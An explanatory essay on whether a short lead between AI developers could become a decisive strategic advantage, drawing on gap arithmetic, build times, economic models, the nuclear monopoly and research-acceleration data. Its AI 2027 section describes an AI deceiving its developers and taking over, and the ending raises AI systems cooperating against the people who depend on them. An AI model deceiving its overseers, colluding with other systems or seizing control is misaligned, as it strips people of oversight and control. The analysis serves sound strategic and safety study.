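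The result depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose a leader that is four months ahead suddenly becomes ten times faster, because its AI has automated its research. The follower continues at today's pace for another T months and then becomes ten times faster too. The gap, in months of today's progress, is:

gap = 4 + 9T

The 9 is the extra progress that the leader makes in each month when only it has sped up.

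| When the follower speeds up | Gap (months of today's progress) | Lag from then on |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 12 days |
| 1 month later | 13 | 1.3 months |
| 2 months later | 22 | 2.2 months |
| 4 months later, when it reaches the same level unaided | 40 | 4 months |
| Not within a year | 112 after a year | Still growing |

The case in the first row could happen if everyone could buy the new research tools, and the case in the second or third if a method leaked. If spies stole the leader's best model, most of the gap could disappear at once, but the follower would fall behind again if it had fewer chips to run the model on. If the follower could progress only five times as fast as today, the gap would widen by five months of today's progress every month.

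The gap in ability between the leading AI developer and its rivals grows if the rivals have to repeat every step themselves, but it shrinks whenever they can skip one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* therefore goes too far in claiming that if the best AI also makes the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow.

Kokotajlo's correction can be tested on one modest acceleration, when reasoning models raised the frontier's pace from 6 to 14 points a year. Open-weight developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, or 7 points at the old pace. In early 2026, they were 8 points behind, or about 7 months at the new pace. Measured this way, the gap in points stayed about the same and the lag in months halved, as the correction would predict.

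Starting the comparison in July 2024 gives the opposite result. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The lag barely changed, but the frontier was moving more than twice as fast by then, so the gap in ability roughly doubled. There are too few models here to tell which pattern would hold at ten times today's pace.

### Turning better AI into power

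A better AI does not give its owner control of anything until the owner uses it to build or do something. Suppose the leader needs B months to turn its AI into decisive power. A rival needs L months to develop an equally good AI and another D months to build a defence with it. The leader can succeed only if:

B < L + D

Even then, it fails if the rival can stop it by other means, for example with nuclear weapons it already has.

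*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists questions to ask about any proposed route to decisive advantage, including what materials it needs and how long someone would have to control the AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer.

Chip factories and data centres take much longer to build than leads in AI have lasted. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 15 months to 5.5 years for a data centre. Suppose a rival is four months behind and needs another six months after catching up to prepare its defence. A leader that must first build a data centre would be too late to gain a decisive advantage, because the data centre would take at least 15 months and the rival would be ready in ten.

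If the rival also needs a new data centre, the leader may still finish four months ahead. But construction sites are visible, and the rival can start building before its AI catches up.

A plan that relies on software could be much faster. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only in April. The organisations disclosed the flaws so that people could fix them, but an attacker with exclusive use of such a model could have found many of them just as quickly. It is much less clear that knowing about software flaws would let anyone control a nuclear-armed state, or keep control after the defenders had repaired their systems.

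Epoch AI's JS Denain and Anson Ho make a related criticism. They argue that people who predict automated research will quickly produce technologies such as nanotechnology often consider only how capable the AI will be, and not how hard the technology is to build. They propose working through the engineering with explicit assumptions about what the AI can do. Anyone who claims that a four-month lead would be enough should be able to do the same for the weapon or other technology they have in mind.

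### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until other economies hardly mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility. Today, countries' growth rates don't generally rise with their size. But once AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more AI workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise as it gets bigger. Forethought uses this formula for output Y after t years:

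Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one economy starts at size 1, another at size 0.5, and k is 0.025. After 30 years, the first has grown to 4 and the second to 0.8. The larger economy has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to five times its size.

In this model, trade stops a country from outgrowing the rest of the world unless it starts with more than half of world output, because the other countries can grow together as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought suggests that AI could raise that share to around 70% if it helped the United States as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain.

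Forethought considers copying the most serious objection. Other countries could learn from a product's announcement, as rivals did from o1's, and take apart exported robots to see how they work. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the world only with a determined national effort to keep its technology from spreading.

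A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying would still happen at an ordinary human pace. If China were progressing 100 times as fast as normal, ideas would not flow to the United States 100 times as fast to compensate. This is convincing for knowledge that people carry in their heads but less so for digital copying, since MiniMax moved nearly half its Claude traffic to a new model within a day. A leader could prevent such copying by keeping its best models entirely private, but it would give up the income from selling them.

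Sytsma modelled how an early lead in AI might become permanent economic dominance. The model has a leader and a follower, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen assumptions. Capital adjusts quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

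| Head start | Runs that return to balance (fast / slow capital) | Runs with a 100-fold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A head start eight times as long made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged. Convergence depended mostly on whether having better AI helps the leader widen its lead. In the simplest version of the model, the gap in AI quality changes at a constant rate λ. At λ = 0.1, the gap doubles about every seven years, and at λ = −0.15, it halves in under five. Among the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ.

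These percentages are not probabilities of what will happen. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five in eight runs a lead in quality was self-reinforcing by assumption. The upper limit comes from speculative estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners keep control of it.

Sytsma's results are more useful for showing what could make a short lead last. A leader can use its early income to buy hardware, and its wider use of AI can provide data for better models. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma notes that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in use or infrastructure. But these economic routes are slow. Even in the runs where gains in AI quality led to further gains, the leader took about ten years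 on average to reach a 100-fold income gap. If the follower began a strong effort to hold the leader back when the gap was fivefold, it prevented the extreme outcome in 93% of cases without that feedback, but in only 12% with it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it world domination. That monopoly lasted about 16 times as long as the typical recent lead between AI companies.

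Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or could have built one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear materials. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

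Participants in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether a first strike would have worked. One argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its few weapons and then kept the Soviet Union off balance while it built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would also have had to get past its air defences, and the loss of a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe.

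The United States had a long lead (L), but it also needed a long time to build enough bombs and bombers (B). A very powerful AI might shorten that time. It could also make victory less destructive, and Bostrom considers the destruction a war would have caused one reason for American restraint. He thinks a country advanced enough to disarm all the others without killing anyone would find a first strike much more tempting.

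Unlike the atomic bomb, a better AI might help scientists invent its successor ten times faster. At ten times today's pace, a lead of about five months would equal 49 months of today's progress.

The reading group also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred soldiers defeated states with millions of people. Disease and local allies contributed much to these victories, so some participants doubted that Spanish technology had been decisive. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could use human allies in the same way. The two cases suggest that the length of a technological lead does not reliably predict its political result. The Americans did not want to conquer the world given what it would have taken, and the Spanish could exploit weaknesses that had little to do with Spanish weapons.

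### Sabotage and slow adoption

Rivals might also try to stop the leader, a possibility the argument so far leaves out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that feared another's AI would attack the project before it was finished. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. They expect this threat to deter any country from trying to dominate the others through AI, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attacks. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction".

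If they are right, the lead has to last only until a rival decides to act, and a larger lead could make an attack more likely. Large data centres are difficult to hide and fairly easy to damage. But the rival also has to know it is in danger. A new training method can produce a large jump in ability without any new construction, and outsiders may not notice for months. In 2026, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A government that did notice might still hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country with only a benchmark score as evidence.

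In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world slowly, however quickly the models improve. People have to build useful products around a model, and organisations then have to change how they work, which can take decades. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the layout of their buildings. If so, a rival would have plenty of time to catch up before the leader's economy or armed forces had changed much.

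This is a strong objection to any route that depends on the whole economy. It is weaker for a leader that uses its AI mainly to do AI research or to attack computer systems, since a few thousand people in one organisation can change their habits much faster than a country can. Adoption time, like construction time, therefore depends on the route to power.

### The two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how a short lead might matter even if it never gave anyone control of the world. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and its AI eventually makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Chinese government spies steal one of the company's models, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays only about two months behind.

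In the scenario, AI progress runs at roughly 50 times the normal pace, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. The people in charge still consider the lead dangerously small. When they find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, they must choose between slowing down to make it safe and racing on to stay ahead of China. In one of the two endings, they race on and the AI later takes over.

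The lead in this story is long enough to make the leader's AI far more capable than its rival's, but too short for the company to feel it has time to be careful. The humans who were ahead ultimately gain nothing from it. A short lead is therefore no reason to worry less about this kind of danger, and may even add to it.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

Most arguments for a decisive advantage rely on AI making AI research much faster. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of this effect in September, just as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

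OpenAI gave more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

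If agents did a share f of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. At 23%, it would go 1.3 times as fast, and at 46%, 1.9 times. A tenfold acceleration would require 90%. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, have to check the results and often wait for computing power. It could also be larger, because agents can try experiments that nobody would have had time for. Still, the rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

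The ECI should eventually show any large acceleration. Epoch AI's data show a clear change in the rate of progress when reasoning models arrived, but no further change up to the middle of 2026. The top score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11.5 points above Fable 5's score in the September data. Over five months, that is a rate of about 27 points a year. However, the two scores come from different fits of the index, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra moved by three points within weeks. If Fable 5.2's score is three points too high on the September scale, the rate falls to about 20 points a year. One record is weak evidence that progress is speeding up again, and it will take several more models to confirm it.

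Forecasters have moved their timelines much earlier in response to this kind of evidence. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

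The main evidence for these forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That estimate is much weaker evidence that the speedup will reach tenfold, because the remaining work may be the hardest to automate and computing power may limit how many ideas researchers can test. But if the forecasts are even roughly right, the acceleration could begin while the leading companies are still only a few months apart.

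### Which parts of the argument the record tests

The leads from 2023 to 2026 are good evidence of how easily rivals can reproduce a new kind of model under present conditions, as DeepSeek did with o1. Since GPT-4, no developer has stayed years ahead just by finding a better method first, and anyone who expects that to happen at today's pace has to explain why it hasn't happened already.

We can infer much less from the record about a period in which AI does most of the research. No developer has had an AI that made it ten times faster than its rivals, so nobody knows whether followers would speed up at the same time or only months later. Developers have also had strong reasons to sell their best models quickly. A company that expected its AI to transform its own research might keep the model to itself, and followers would then have no outputs to copy. Companies have kept valuable work private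 for a while, as with Mythos Preview and the restricted cryptography findings, but neither gave its holder anything close to control over other countries.

Public rankings also do not measure whether a leader could turn better AI into military or political power. That depends on factories, nuclear deterrence, the behaviour of governments and the leader's intentions. For example, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another at finding software flaws, but not whether an army could defend itself against a country that owned the better model.

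Short leads therefore count against a decisive advantage only if progress stays within the range of speeds seen so far, or if rivals speed up almost as soon as the leader does. Short leads also make it more likely that several projects would begin a takeoff at about the same time, which would make it harder for any of them to gain a decisive advantage. But under Bostrom's assumptions, a three-month lead can be enough if the final, fastest phase lasts three months or less.

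Many arguments that AI is dangerous don't depend on one project being ahead. If governments and companies hand important decisions to many AI systems with similar faults, those systems could fail at the same time or cooperate against the people who depend on them. Kokotajlo later came to think that something like this was the most plausible route to disaster. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a race between great powers would end in one of three ways: one side wins a decisive advantage, people lose control of powerful AI, or a major war breaks out. Only the first requires a long enough lead, and the other two could happen even if the leading projects were a week apart.
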